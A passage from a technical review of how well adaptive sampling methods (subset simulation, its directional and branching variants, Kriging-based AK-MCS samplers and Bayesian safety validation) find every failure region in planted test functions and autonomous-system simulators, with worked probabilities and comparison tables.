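The chance of hitting every failure region at random depends heavily on the space sampled. As the previous section explained, 20,000 tests drawn from the normal distribution have about a 98% chance of hitting all four branches of the four-branch function with k = 7. If the tests are instead drawn evenly from the square in which both inputs lie between −5 and 5, 35 are enough for a 96% chance. Failures cover nearly half of that square, with each branch filling about 12% or 13% of it. An adaptive search that began with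 20 random points from the square would hit every branch in about 74% of runs before it adapted. Perfect recall after 100 tests is therefore impressive if the search can draw only from the normal distribution, but not if it can sample the square. The baseline should use the same limits and sampling distribution as the search's starting points.

*LLMSec-AV* (2026), which tests tools that look for weaknesses in autonomous vehicle software, credits a tool with finding a known weakness if it flags a line within 10 lines of it. A tool that flags enough lines will therefore score some hits by coincidence. To measure this effect, the study moves the flags in each file to random lines within the sections of code that the tool had flagged, keeping the number of flags the same. It attributes only the difference between the tool's recall and the recall of the shuffled flags to the tool's ability to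 locate weaknesses. A failure search needs the same correction if its scoring rule accepts any test within some distance of a known failure.

Recall should also be reported with the number of runs used, preferably as a curve. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024) ranks samples by their predicted probability of failure, then plots the share of failures recovered against the number of samples kept, with randomly ordered samples for comparison. Such a curve shows readers whether a method has an advantage at the number of runs they can do. But the paper measures recall as a share of failing samples, not of regions, so a search with 90% recall could still have missed an entire region containing a tenth of the failures.

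A single figure for speed is easier to misread. Li and colleagues average the number of evaluations needed to find every peak, counting each failed run as using the maximum budget. Suppose the budget is 50,000 evaluations, and a search succeeds after 10,000 in one run but fails in four others. Its average is 42,000, which looks like the result of a slow but successful search even though four of the five runs failed. Li and colleagues used budgets ranging from 50,000 to 400,000 evaluations per run, whereas the search on the simulated four-legged robot described earlier used 30 scenarios. A peak ratio measured after 400,000 evaluations gives almost no information about what a method can find in 30.

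## Which planted problems make subset simulation miss a region?

Subset simulation is a popular adaptive sampler for rare failures. Au and Beck proposed it in 2001 in *Estimation of small failure probabilities in high dimensions by subset simulation*, which has more than 2,200 citations. According to OpenTURNS's *Subset sampling method*, nuclear physicists had used the same idea since the early 1950s under the name "splitting". That page lists the ability to handle several failure regions among the method's strengths, but includes a warning that counterexamples exist. Breitung published a set of them as a preprint in 2017 and in a journal in 2019. His problems have two inputs and explicit formulas, so one can work out by hand where subset simulation loses a region.

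### From 500 landings to a probability

The landing problem from the first section is an easy case. Suppose the method uses 500 tests per level and keeps a tenth of them each time, as Breitung did.

Subset simulation first draws 500 landings at random from the assumed distribution and ranks them by g. It keeps the 50 with the lowest values, whether or not any of them failed, and uses the highest value among those 50 as its first threshold. This threshold would be about 1.56, and the 50 landings would be about 13 long ones and 37 short ones.

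Each survivor then starts a Markov chain, a sequence of tests in which each is a random step from the one before. The method proposes new values for the wind and the height error, and tends to reject values that are much less likely than the current ones. It then runs the simulator, and the chain moves to the new landing if g is at or below the threshold. Otherwise the chain stays where it is. Fifty chains of ten landings, including the survivors, make a new level of 500 landings, all at or below the threshold.

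The method repeats the ranking, the cut and the chains until at least a tenth of a level has failed. Here the second threshold would be about 0.6, and about 79 landings in the third level would fail. The estimated failure probability is the product of the fractions kept:

0.1 × 0.1 × 79/500 ≈ 0.00158.

This takes about 1,400 simulator runs, because the survivors don't need to be rerun. The same number of random landings would produce about two failures.

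Overruns make up about 13 of the 50 survivors after the first cut and 9 after the second, but the method doesn't reserve places for them. It ranks all tests on one scale, so a region keeps its survivors only if the tests leading towards it have low values of g at every level. If a region loses its last survivor, the search can reach it again only if a chain from elsewhere jumps there, and chains mostly take short steps. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022), in *Branching Subset Simulation*, call the method greedy for this reason.

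### A decoy slope

To exploit this greed, Breitung built a function that falls quickly towards an unimportant region and slowly towards the important one. It is the smaller of two expressions:

- g₁ = 0.85 − 0.1u₁ up to u₁ = 3.5, and 4 − u₁ beyond it
- g₂ = 2.3 − u₂ up to u₂ = 2, and 0.5 − 0.1u₂ beyond it

The system fails if u₁ reaches 4 or u₂ reaches 5. These two areas overlap, so the failure set is one connected piece. Its two design points are (4, 0) and (0, 5). The near region, beyond u₁ = 4, has a probability of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, which is 99% of the total. The far region has only 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

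An autonomous system could easily behave this way. A landing aircraft's safety margin might shrink steadily as the wind rises but hardly change with the height error until the error is large enough to trigger the wrong flight mode.

We can use the formula to calculate the thresholds for an infinitely large sample and the share of its survivors that lie on the way to the near region.

| Probability remaining | Threshold on g | Near side: u₁ above | Far side: u₂ above | Share on near side |
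|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.685 | 1.65 | 1.62 | 49% |
| 1% | 0.267 | 3.73 | 2.33 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.189 | 3.81 | 3.11 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 0.111 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 50% |
| Failure (0.0032%) | 0 | 4 | 5 | 99% |

The near side starts with half the survivors and should end with nearly all of them, but at the second cut it has only 1%. If there are 50 survivors, the near side has about half a test on average. A run will often have no survivors there, and then all its chains climb towards the far region.

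Kinnear and DiazDelaO ran subset simulation on this function 100 times with the same settings, and 77 runs never reached the area around the near design point. If an average of half a test in that area survived the second cut, and tests survived independently, about 62% of runs would have no survivors there. The actual rate is presumably higher because tests from the same chain lie close together and tend to survive or drop out as a group.

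When subset simulation misses the near region, it needs about 3,200 simulator runs to reach the far one. The same number of purely random tests would hit the near region about 10% of the time, compared with 23% for subset simulation. That is a small advantage for a method designed to find rare failures.

The 23 successful runs didn't give good estimates either. The average over all 100 runs was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, against a reference value of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Since the 77 misses contribute almost nothing to that average, the successful runs must have averaged about 10⁻⁴, roughly three times the reference value. A single lucky test among 50 survivors counts for 2% of the level when it should count for 1%, and this excess carries through the later levels.

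### Decoys in the inputs and in the gaps

A decoy can also come from the distribution of an input. In another of Breitung's examples, the function 0.1(52 − 1.5x₁² − x₂²) is smooth, but the second input follows a normal distribution only up to 3.5. Above that it has a much heavier Pareto tail, so extreme values are far more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

In standard normal space, the nearest failures lie about 4.6 from the origin, in the direction of large x₂. Failures caused by x₁ alone are about 5.9 away. Near the origin, however, g falls faster with x₁, and in Breitung's run the samples moved in the x₁ direction. Heavy-tailed wind gusts or sensor errors could produce the same effect in a simulator that responds smoothly to all its inputs.

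Breitung also planted a problem in which the number of separate safe areas changes between levels:

g = 30/(A² + 1) + 20/(B² + 1) − 5,

where A = 4(u₁ + 2)²/9 + u₂²/25 and B = (u₁ − 2.5)²/4 + (u₂ − 0.5)²/25. The graph has two hills, one on each side of the origin, with a pass between them at a height of about 7.5. For any threshold above that height, the tests that count as safe form two islands, and the gap between them counts as failing. Once the threshold drops below the pass, the islands merge and the gap closes in the middle.

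The early survivors gather in this gap because it has low values of g and is close to the origin, where most tests land. As the threshold drops, they can only move outwards along the gap, where the nearest true failures are about 5.3 from the origin. The nearest failure overall is about 4.3 away, on the far side of the taller hill, where almost no early tests land. Breitung reports that the samples moved in the wrong direction. The method relies on the early levels being a rough, enlarged version of the failure set, but here they have a different shape.

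### One failure set, two functions

Subset simulation uses g only to rank tests, so replacing g with its cube would change neither which tests survive nor the estimate. But when g is the smaller of two expressions, changing just one of them can change which tests survive, even if every input that failed before still fails.

Breitung's example is the one from the first section that fails when u₁ > 5 or u₂ < −4. With g = min(5 − u₁, 4 + u₂), subset simulation goes to the nearer design point, (0, −4), and estimates a probability of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is correct. He then replaces 4 + u₂ with a logistic curve,

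1/(1 + exp(−2(u₂ + 4))) − 0.5,

which changes sign at the same place. He reports that the samples now converge on (5, 0) and that the estimate drops to about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, roughly a hundred times too low. The failure set hasn't changed at all.

The printed formula doesn't seem to give this result. The logistic curve never rises above 0.5, and 5 − u₁ is below 0.5 only when u₁ exceeds 4.5, so the logistic curve sets g for almost every early test. Ranking tests by that curve is the same as ranking them by u₂, which should lead the survivors to the correct design point. Breitung may have run a version with a scale factor that the text omits. For example, multiplying the logistic curve by 100 would not change the failure set, but it would make 5 − u₁ the smaller expression for nearly all early tests, and the survivors would then move toward (5, 0).

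Yang, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions*, studied systems whose components have linear, scaled or exponential limit-state functions, and found that the choice of form can affect how well subset simulation performs. Putting all the components on a common scale removed the effect of scaling but didn't fix the problem with exponential forms. They propose a generalized version that is robust as long as the change of form preserves each component's failure set and whether the component rises or falls with its inputs. This fix works on component functions, so it is less obviously useful when a simulator returns only one combined number.

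Testers of autonomous systems also make this choice, often without much thought. If they score a simulated drive by the smaller of a distance in metres and a time in seconds, switching from metres to centimetres could send the search towards a different kind of failure.

### Four equal regions

Subset simulation can also lose regions when there is no decoy. Breitung's function β²/2 − |u₁u₂| has four identical failure regions that don't touch, one in each quadrant, so the count is four whether you count connected pieces or design points. In his plotted runs, β²/2 is 15, which puts the design points at (±3.87, ±3.87) and makes the failure probability about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

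The full results of the fifty runs mentioned in the first section are:

| Regions found | Runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 | 9 |

The mean recall is (1 × 1 + 11 × 2 + 29 × 3 + 9 × 4)/200 = 73%, far above the complete-recovery rate of 18%, because most runs missed exactly one region.

The method can lose a region even though 50 survivors average 12 or 13 per quadrant. A run needs about seven rounds of selection to reach a probability this low, and the number of survivors in each quadrant fluctuates from round to round. Groups of neighbouring tests again survive or drop out together, which makes the fluctuations larger. Once a quadrant is empty, it will probably stay empty, because a chain would have to cross the safe strip along an axis in one step. Chance determines which region disappears, whereas on the decoy problem it is nearly always the important one.

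Kanjilal and Bect's results don't support Breitung's earlier concern that missing some of the design points might make the method systematically underestimate the failure probability, even if an engineer combined several runs. They used the same function with 12 in place of 15, and their 10,000 standard runs with 500 tests per level gave an average estimate of 1.52 × 10⁻⁶, slightly above the reference value of 1.33 × 10⁻⁶. Symmetry prevents the underestimation here, as described in the previous section.

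### A separate threshold for each direction

Kanjilal and Bect's remedy, directional subset simulation, divides the space into wedge-shaped bins that start at the origin. At each level, it ranks each bin's tests separately and sets a threshold for that bin, so a bin where g falls slowly keeps about the same fraction of its tests as one where g falls quickly. When a bin reaches failure, the method stops exploring it and tests the others instead. It then adds up the estimated probabilities of all the bins.

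They cut the decoy problem in half in three ways. A diagonal cut put the two design points in different bins. A horizontal cut ran through the middle of the near region, leaving half of it in a bin without the decoy. A vertical cut left the whole near region in the same bin as half of the decoy. Each setting had 10,000 runs, and the table gives the root-mean-square error of log₁₀ p̂, so an error of 1 means estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten.

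| Tests per level | Standard | Diagonal cut | Horizontal cut | Vertical cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.14 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 2.13 |
| 500 | 1.89 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.88 |
| 1,000 | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 1.58 |
| 4,000 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.75 |

With 500 tests per level, the standard method is typically wrong by a factor of nearly 80, and the diagonal cut reduces that to about three. Most of the standard method's estimates are far too low, even though their average is almost exact (see the previous section). The standard method used an average of 4,527 simulator runs and the diagonal version 4,816, so extra testing doesn't explain the improvement. Even with 4,000 tests per level and more than 29,000 runs, the standard method did worse than the diagonal version with 4,816.

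The vertical cut removes the entire gain because the decoy still ranks first in the bin that contains the near region, so the search fails as it did before. An engineer who already knows roughly where the failures are can choose good bins, and Kanjilal and Bect expect that experts often will. Without that knowledge, the obvious default is one bin for each combination of positive and negative inputs. That makes four bins with two inputs but more than a million with 20, and every bin needs enough tests to set its own threshold. Kanjilal and Bect suggest that a future version could create bins automatically by clustering the tests at each level.

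Two features of the method would also limit its recall on other problems. Because it stops exploring a bin at the first failures it reaches, it could miss a second region further out in the same direction. It also ends the run when the unfinished bins could add no more than a thousandth to the estimated probability. This rule is sensible for estimating total risk but poor for listing defects, because it can skip low-probability regions. In the decoy problem, the far region holds 0.9% of the probability, enough to keep the search going. If that region began at u₂ = 6 instead of 5, its share would be about 0.003%, and a run would normally stop before finding it.

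The previous section described the opposite result on the four-region problem, where the standard method missed regions but had a slightly lower probability error with 1,000 tests per level. The same was true at every other sample size that Kanjilal and Bect compared. With 500 tests per level, the error was 0.40 for the standard method and 0.44 for the directional version with one bin per quadrant. With 4,000, the errors were 0.16 and 0.17. Splitting each quadrant into two bins made the directional estimate slightly worse still, because eight thresholds then had to be set from the same number of tests.

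The directional version would probably rank first by recall, but Kanjilal and Bect show recall only in plots of typical runs. Their statistics from 10,000 runs cover only the probability estimates, so readers can't calculate a complete-recovery rate to compare with Breitung's 18%. Kanjilal and Bect consider the loss of accuracy acceptable when an engineer needs to identify every failure mode.

### Larger samples, repeated runs and branching

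For subset simulation, 500 tests per level is a small sample. On the decoy problem, a run that finds only the far region has a log error of about 2. If such runs caused all of the standard method's error, they would make up about 85% of runs with 500 tests per level but only 12% with 4,000.

Repeating a small search can work too, if the engineer pools the failures from all the searches. If the four equal regions are equally easy to lose and the searches are independent, Breitung's counts imply that two pooled searches would find all four regions about 72% of the time, and four would about 98% of the time. The decoy problem is harder because each search has a 77% chance of missing the near region. A 95% chance of finding it takes 12 searches, or about 38,000 simulator runs, compared with about 95,000 for random testing.

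Repeating the run may also help the engineer notice that something is wrong. On the decoy problem, runs that miss the near region give estimates around 3 × 10⁻⁷, while runs that find it average about 10⁻⁴, a difference that is easy to notice. However, there is a 27% chance that five runs will all miss the near region and roughly agree on the wrong answer.

Kinnear and DiazDelaO prefer to change the algorithm. They point out that an engineer could use more tests, keep a larger fraction of them or let the chains take longer steps, but with a black box can't know in advance how much to change these settings, and each change can waste runs. Their branching version looks for separate routes to failure at each level. It pairs up some of the tests and runs the simulator at the midpoint of each pair. If the midpoint is further from failure than both tests, the two tests are probably on different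 routes. The method groups the tests by route, draws a boundary between the groups and starts a separate subset simulation on each side. They later published this line of work as *Niching subset simulation* (2025), named after the niching methods of multimodal optimisation.

On the decoy problem, the branching version had a lower probability error than the standard method for the same number of simulator runs, at every setting they tried. The advantage shrank but remained when they added 48 inputs that had no effect on g. In an optimisation test on a function with four equal peaks, they also counted how many peaks each method found, which is recall by count. The branching version found more in every two-dimensional comparison and in all but one of the comparisons with 50 inputs.

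Branching can still lose a region. In the run that Kinnear and DiazDelaO illustrate, a budget of 50 midpoints allows the method to compare only ten of the 500 tests in a level. A route that held 5% of the tests would have a 60% chance of not appearing among those ten. Such a miss is less likely in the decoy problem, because about half the tests are on the near side after the first cut, and a boundary drawn then protects them from the second cut. Kinnear and DiazDelaO also acknowledge that when there are many branches, some may get no chains and stop early.

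The newer method in Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, separates finding the failures from estimating their probability. It first tries to place tests in every important part of the failure set, then fits a mixture of distributions to those tests and uses the mixture for importance sampling. They report that the method consistently avoided the breakdowns of earlier methods on several functions with more than one failure region.

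None of this answers Breitung's objection from the first section, that someone who has only the output of subset simulation can't tell when it needs more samples. He discusses a check proposed by Au and Wang, looking for sudden bends in the curve of estimated probability against threshold. It helps with one of their examples, in which the samples move in the right direction but have trouble reaching the failures. He doesn't see how it could reveal that samples are moving in the wrong direction, as they do in his own examples.

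He imagines a contest in which one side invents harder problems and the other solves each one by adding samples, until subset simulation needs as many samples as random testing. He advises using the method only where something else can confirm the result. He favours searching directly for design points with FORM and SORM, but this has a similar weakness. The search must start from several places, as he accepts, and a tester can't tell from a black box how many are enough.

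## How well do surrogate-based samplers find every planted region?

Subset simulation takes thousands of runs partly because it uses each result only to rank tests and start new chains. A surrogate-based sampler chooses each new test using a surrogate model built from all its past results. On the four-branch function, these samplers often estimate the failure probability to within a few percent after 50 to 200 runs. Most papers report only the probability, so it is harder to tell whether the samplers find all four branches. On a function with 25 separate failure regions, the best-known version stopped when its estimate was still a quarter too low.

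### How AK-MCS works

Echard, Gayton and Lemaire introduced AK-MCS (active Kriging Monte Carlo simulation) in 2011, and many later methods are variants of it. Kriging is another name for fitting a Gaussian process, a surrogate model that gives two numbers for any untested point: a predicted value of g, and a standard deviation showing how far off the prediction may be. The standard deviation is zero where the simulator has already run and grows with distance from those points. Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot (2026), in *AK-MCS-C2*, set out the method roughly as follows:

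1. Draw a large population of points from the assumed distribution, without running the simulator on them.
2. Run the simulator on a few of them (20 out of 10,000 in their tests).
3. Fit the Gaussian process to the results.
4. For every point in the population, calculate U = |predicted g| / standard deviation.
5. If any U is below 2, run the simulator where U is smallest and go back to step 3.
6. Once every U is at least 2, stop. The estimated failure probability is the share of the population with a predicted g of zero or less.

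A low U means the surrogate can't reliably classify the point as safe or failing. If the standard deviation is 1, a predicted g of 0.5 gives a U of 0.5, and a run there would be useful. A predicted g of 6 gives a U of 6, and the search skips the point.

AK-MCS can work with few runs because it uses the values of g, not just whether each test failed. When k = 7, a set of 20 starting points drawn from the normal distribution has a 96% chance of including no failures. But g falls towards every branch, so the surrogate can predict failures further out than any point tested.

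### What the stopping rule guarantees

If the Gaussian process's error estimates are correct, its prediction has the wrong sign at a point with probability Φ(−U), a formula used in *Reliability analysis for data-driven noisy models using active learning* (Pires, Moustapha and colleagues, 2024). This probability is 2.3% at U = 2, so when the search stops, the surrogate has at least a 97.7% chance of having the right sign at each point in the population.

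That guarantee is weak when failures are rare. A population of 10,000 contains about 22 failures when k = 7, but a 2.3% error rate at every point would allow about 230 mistakes. The expected number is usually far smaller because most points are far from the boundary and have a much higher U, but this again assumes that the surrogate's error estimates are accurate.

A surrogate can be badly wrong and still give a small standard deviation. It estimates from past runs how quickly g changes, so if those runs all lie where g changes slowly, it will model g as changing slowly everywhere. Suppose it predicts a margin of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5 in a region where the system fails. U is 6 there, which implies a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, so the search never tests the region and can stop without finding it.

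*Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (Moran and Morato, 2025, revised 2026) reports a similar case. When U guided the search on the four-branch function with k = 6, the surrogate implied little uncertainty about the failure probability even though the actual error was relatively large.

The population can also leave out a region, which the search then can't test. With 10,000 points and k = 7, each linear branch has 2.3 points on average, and there is nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one of the two branches has none. A larger population solves this, and Moran and Morato draw a million new candidate points at every step.

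U is one of many *learning functions*, rules that score candidate points to choose the next run. Pires and colleagues explain that a learning function has to balance exploitation (refining the boundary already found) against exploration (testing where the surrogate is uncertain). Too much exploitation can map one part of the boundary accurately but miss other regions, while too much exploration wastes runs on points too improbable to matter much. Moran and Morato found that U was almost purely exploitative throughout. An older rule, the expected feasibility function (EFF), balanced the two evenly at first and shifted towards exploitation after about 25 steps.

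### Results on the four-branch function

Pires and colleagues chose the four-branch function because, they say, learning functions tend to get stuck on it and fail to discover all the branches. They do not present this as a result they measured. Their experiments added random noise to g, which makes getting stuck more likely because the uncertainty at a point never drops to zero and an ordinary learning function may keep returning to the same area. They used a version of U that scores each point by how much a run there would reduce the chance of misclassifying it.

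The table compares their results with those of four other studies, including *An Efficient Multiple-Point Active Kriging Method for Reliability Assessment* (Gouda, Battisti and colleagues, 2026). None of the five studies reports how many branches each repeated search found.

| Study | Version | Runs per search | Repeats | Error in failure probability | Spread between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
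| Jaber and colleagues | k = 7 | 47 to 53 | 50 | Medians 3.6% to 8.1% too low | Standard deviation 22.5% to 33.2% of the mean |
| Pires and colleagues | k = 6, noisy | Up to 610 | 50 | Small after about 200 runs | Box plots |
| Moran and Morato | k = 6 and k = 7 | 200 | 15 | U nearly always missed targets of 0.1% and 0.2% | Percentile ranges |
| Gerasimov and Vořechovský | k = 7, pass or fail only | 200 | 500 | 8.6% too low in one run | Very small |
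| Gouda and colleagues | k = 7 | 39.7 on average | 10 | Average 2.3% too high | Not given |

In the tests by Jaber and colleagues, U produced the 8.1% error. EFF's estimate was 3.6% too low, and those from two new learning functions were 3.6% and 5.8% too low. (With k = 6, the four used 51 to 66 runs and their medians were all within 2%.) When k = 7, one linear branch has about 10% of the probability, so an 8.1% shortfall could mean a missed branch, a slightly misplaced boundary or bad luck in drawing the population. U's median corresponds to 20.5 failures among 10,000 points, where about 22 would be expected.

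Even with a perfect surrogate, random sampling with 10,000 points would give the estimates a spread (standard deviation divided by mean) of about 21%. EFF and the two new functions had spreads of 22.5% to 23.6%, so their surrogates added little error. U had a spread of 33%. Missed linear branches can't explain this, because even if half the runs missed one, the spread would rise only to about 22%. Some runs must have made larger errors, perhaps by missing a curved branch or several branches at once.

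Gerasimov and Vořechovský's triangle-based method had almost the same error as U, about 8%, but apparently for a different reason. The method uses only whether each test passed or failed. When they fitted a smooth surrogate to the values of g at the points the method had chosen, the estimates became very accurate with as few as 35 runs. The search had therefore reached all the important parts of the boundary, and most of its error came from drawing the boundary too crudely. Only a count of branches would distinguish these two causes of error.

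Moran and Morato suspect that U gets trapped in some of the failure regions. This is plausible, but they measured only the error in the probability. A search could find all four branches and still miss a target of 0.1% because it placed one boundary slightly wrong.

Gouda and colleagues designed their method for multiple regions. It runs subset simulation on the surrogate, clusters the predicted failures and directs some of the importance sampling at each cluster. A statistical criterion chooses the number of clusters, so the user doesn't need to know how many regions exist. They say that the method consistently identifies the four regions, but they support this with plots of clusters, not a count of successful searches. Even if all ten searches succeeded, the true miss rate could be as high as 26%. The 1.6% spread they report measures sampling error within a search, not variation between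 searches. The method clusters only predicted failures, so clustering can't recover a failure region that the surrogate predicts to be safe.

Another test problem has two disconnected regions. The 25 searches on it averaged 27.5 runs each, and their average estimate of the failure probability was 5% too high. The smaller region holds more than a quarter of that probability, so most of the searches must have found both regions, although the average could hide a few misses. By the design-point rule, this problem has three regions, because one of the two disconnected regions contains two design points.

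### Twenty-five regions

The modified Rastrigin function is harder. It also has two standard normal inputs, but its value rises and falls like an egg box:

g(x₁, x₂) = 10 − (x₁² − 5 cos 2πx₁) − (x₂² − 5 cos 2πx₂).

Gerasimov and Vořechovský count 24 closed islands of failure inside the safe area and one open failure region around it. The total failure probability is about 7.3%, so failures aren't rare, but the islands are small and there is little in g to indicate where the next one is.

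Jaber and colleagues repeated the search 50 times with each learning function on this problem. With U, the median search stopped after 409 runs with an estimate 25.7% too low. They explain that the standard deviation collapsed around the islands already explored, so U passed the threshold everywhere while entire islands remained undiscovered. About five of the larger central islands together hold as much probability as the estimate missed. By a rough calculation from the formula, 409 random tests would on average hit regions that together hold about 72% of the probability. If U's whole shortfall came from undiscovered islands, the islands it found hold about 74%, so the surrogate was barely better than random testing at finding them.

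EFF did much better, with a median error of 0.7% after 564 runs. So did the two new learning functions, with median errors of 0.6% after 525 runs and 0.3% after 541. Both use conformal prediction, which sets error margins without assuming that the surrogate's own standard deviation is right. The method leaves out each past run in turn, checks how badly the surrogate predicts it and widens the margins to match. The search then tests the point with the widest margin among those that could be either safe or failing. It stops when its upper and lower bounds on the failure probability are within 0.001 of each other.

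The medians make these two functions look more reliable than they were. Random variation in the population alone would give a spread of about 3.6% on this problem, and EFF's spread was 3.2%. The conformal versions had spreads of 12.8% and 10.8%, so some of their 50 searches were probably far off, perhaps because they also stopped before finding every island.

The stopping tolerance of 0.001 is also less safe on other problems. It is smaller than the probability of any closed island on the Rastrigin function, but on the four-branch function with k = 7, it is 45% of the total failure probability and more than four times the probability of a linear branch. The bounds could therefore meet the tolerance with a whole branch still in doubt. The conformal guarantee doesn't help much with rare regions either. In the more cautious version, the margins should contain the true value for at least 90%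 of new points on average, but a linear branch has only 0.02% of the points and could lie entirely within the other 10%. The 90% figure also assumes that the search didn't choose its own tests, as Jaber and colleagues acknowledge.

Gerasimov and Vořechovský did count regions on this function. They used every tenth run to fill gaps across the whole space, and their search took about 2,500 runs to hit all 16 of the most central islands. Random testing would probably have done at least as well. The smallest of those islands each have a probability of about 0.2%, so 2,500 random tests have about a 97% chance of hitting all 16, and about 1,150 tests have an even chance.

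The same method looks far better on Breitung's problem with four equal regions, where subset simulation usually missed at least one. Gerasimov and Vořechovský say that it reliably finds all four, though they give no count over repeated searches. They also say that it had refined the important parts of the boundary after little more than 100 runs. Random testing would need about 137 million runs on average to hit all four, because each has a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The method does better here because the four regions extend outwards without limit, so a search that keeps expanding in every direction must eventually reach them, whereas it can miss a closed island.

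### Do the rankings hold from one problem to the next?

Moran and Morato compared 11 learning functions on seven problems, with 15 repeats each. The table shows the places of four of them, calculated from their published average ranks. "Portfolio" switches between several learning functions, and "linear decay" moves from exploration to exploitation over the first 50 steps.

| Problem | U | EFF | Portfolio | Linear decay |
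|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-branch, k = 6 | 11th | 5th | 2nd | 7th |
| Four-branch, k = 7 | 11th | 7th | 1st | 3rd |
| Hat function, 2 inputs | 4th | 3rd | 9th | 5th |
| Himmelblau function, 2 inputs | 7th | 10th | 4th | 2nd |
| Oscillator, 6 inputs | 6th | 10th | 1st | 3rd |
| Oscillator, 8 inputs | 1st | 8th | 6th | 2nd |
| Sum of 40 inputs | 8th | 5th | 3rd | 9th |

Of the 11 learning functions, U came last on both versions of the four-branch function and first on the eight-input oscillator. Five of the 11 came first on at least one problem. The rank correlation is 0.78 between the two four-branch versions but −0.42 between the k = 6 version and the oscillator, so on this evidence a good result on one of those two problems would, if anything, suggest a poor result on the other. Moran and Morato's explanation is that exploitation works well when there is a single clear boundary to refine,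 while several boundaries require more exploration at the start.

Some of the reshuffling is probably luck. The learning functions were ranked by how many runs each needed to reach a target error, but on five of the seven problems the target was only a third to a fifth of the random error in the probability estimates. With k = 6, for example, the target was 0.1%, while an estimate from 10 million random points has a standard error of about 0.5% even with a perfect surrogate. The exceptions are the eight-input oscillator and the 40-input sum, whose targets were 10% and 7%. U did so consistently badly on the four-branch function that luck is unlikely to be the main reason, but smaller differences in rank mean little.

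The comparison also doesn't test stopping rules. Pires and colleagues credit Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret's 2022 survey and benchmark with showing that nearly all these methods combine a surrogate, a learning function, a way to estimate the probability and a stopping rule. Moran and Morato changed only the learning function and gave every search a fixed budget. This makes the learning functions easier to compare, but it can't show which methods stop too early, as U did when it failed on the Rastrigin function.

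### Tuning to familiar functions

Gerasimov and Vořechovský collected 21 published results for the four-branch function with k = 7. The original AK-MCS needed 96 runs in 2011, and a method from 2021 needed about 24. All 21 estimates are within about 4.5% of the true probability. This suggests the methods usually find every branch, but a method that missed one linear branch in 40% of its searches would still have an average only about 4% too low. Six of the results have no measure of spread.

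Part of the improvement since 2011 may come from familiarity with the function. According to Gerasimov and Vořechovský, some papers report skipping the usual screening stage or setting the regions of interest by hand for this example. A tester who already knows where the branches are can do this, but the user of a black-box simulator can't. Gerasimov and Vořechovský also found that surrogate methods depend heavily on the user's choice of kernel, the formula that determines how similar g should be at neighbouring points. Someone who tries several kernels on the four-branch function and publishes the best result has tuned the method to that function, even if they set no regions by hand. Gerasimov and Vořechovský used the same settings for all their own examples, which is a useful precaution, though they chose the examples themselves.

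Comparisons between papers are also uncertain. Gouda and colleagues report needing 42.5% fewer runs than a rival method, but they took the rival's figure from an earlier paper, so the starting points and stopping rules may have differed. Some papers also print the formula incorrectly. Pires and colleagues, and apparently Marelli and Sudret, print a plus sign where the standard function has a minus. The formula in Gouda and colleagues' paper would make the system fail under the most ordinary conditions. The Pires and Gouda papers both report reference probabilities that match the standard function, so both teams presumably ran the right one.

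A blind test would prevent most of this tuning. The organizer keeps the formulas secret, and entrants send in points and receive values of g. Rózsás and Slobbe set up a challenge with hidden functions in 2019. Hiding the functions stops entrants from placing regions by hand or choosing a kernel to suit a known shape. To measure recall, the organizer would also need to collect the failing tests and check which regions they came from, because a failure probability alone doesn't show which regions an entrant found.

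Surrogate-based samplers have a large advantage over random testing when g is smooth, has few inputs and slopes towards every region. On the four-branch function with k = 7, they usually seem to hit every branch in 100 runs or fewer, compared with about 20,000 for random testing. Most of that advantage can disappear when the failures are closed islands. None of the five studies gives a complete-recovery rate on the four-branch function, although it would be easy to calculate from the failing tests. Jaber and colleagues have published their code, as have Moran and Morato, so anyone could repeat their searches and count how often they hit every branch.

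## How do search methods built for autonomous systems fare on planted problems and on simulators?

The surrogate-based results in the previous section came only from formulas. A few studies have run the same method on both a planted problem and a simulator of an autonomous system, and they come closest to showing that success on one carries over to the other. The methods seem to have found every failure region in the planted problems, but two of the three main studies did not measure recall on the simulators, and the third measured only the share of known failures that its method covered.

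### A surrogate for pass-or-fail results

AK-MCS requires a number that measures how close each test came to failing, which some systems can't provide. A camera-based runway detector, for example, either finds the runway or doesn't. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, by Moss, Kochenderfer and two colleagues at the aviation company Xwing, presents a method for such systems.

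The surrogate is again a Gaussian process, but it predicts the probability that a test will fail. The method assigns each failure a probability just below 1 and each pass a probability just above 0, then converts these to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. It fits the Gaussian process to the log-odds and converts the predictions back to probabilities. The predicted failure boundary is where the probability is 50%.

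Before any tests, every point has a 50% predicted probability of failure. Far from the tests, the prediction moves back towards 50% but usually stays on the same side of 50% as the nearest results. A failure region surrounded by passing tests will therefore usually count as safe until a test lands in it.

Each round runs the system three times, once for each of these rules:

- Exploration picks the point where the surrogate is most uncertain.
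- Boundary refinement picks the point with the highest f̂(1 − f̂) + 0.1σ̂, where f̂ is the predicted probability of failure and σ̂ is the surrogate's standard deviation. The first term peaks at the predicted boundary.
- Failure sampling draws a point at random from the predicted failure area, favouring likely conditions.

The first two rules also favour likely conditions in early rounds, but this preference fades, so the search eventually considers rare conditions too.

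Moss and colleagues tried the rules separately and together on Squares, a planted problem with two square failure regions, one less likely than the other. Each search had 90 tests, and the table gives averages over five searches.

| Rules used | Tests that failed | Error in failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 4% |
| Boundary refinement only | 41% | 94% |
| Failure sampling only | 71% | 22% |
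| All three | 30% | 4% |

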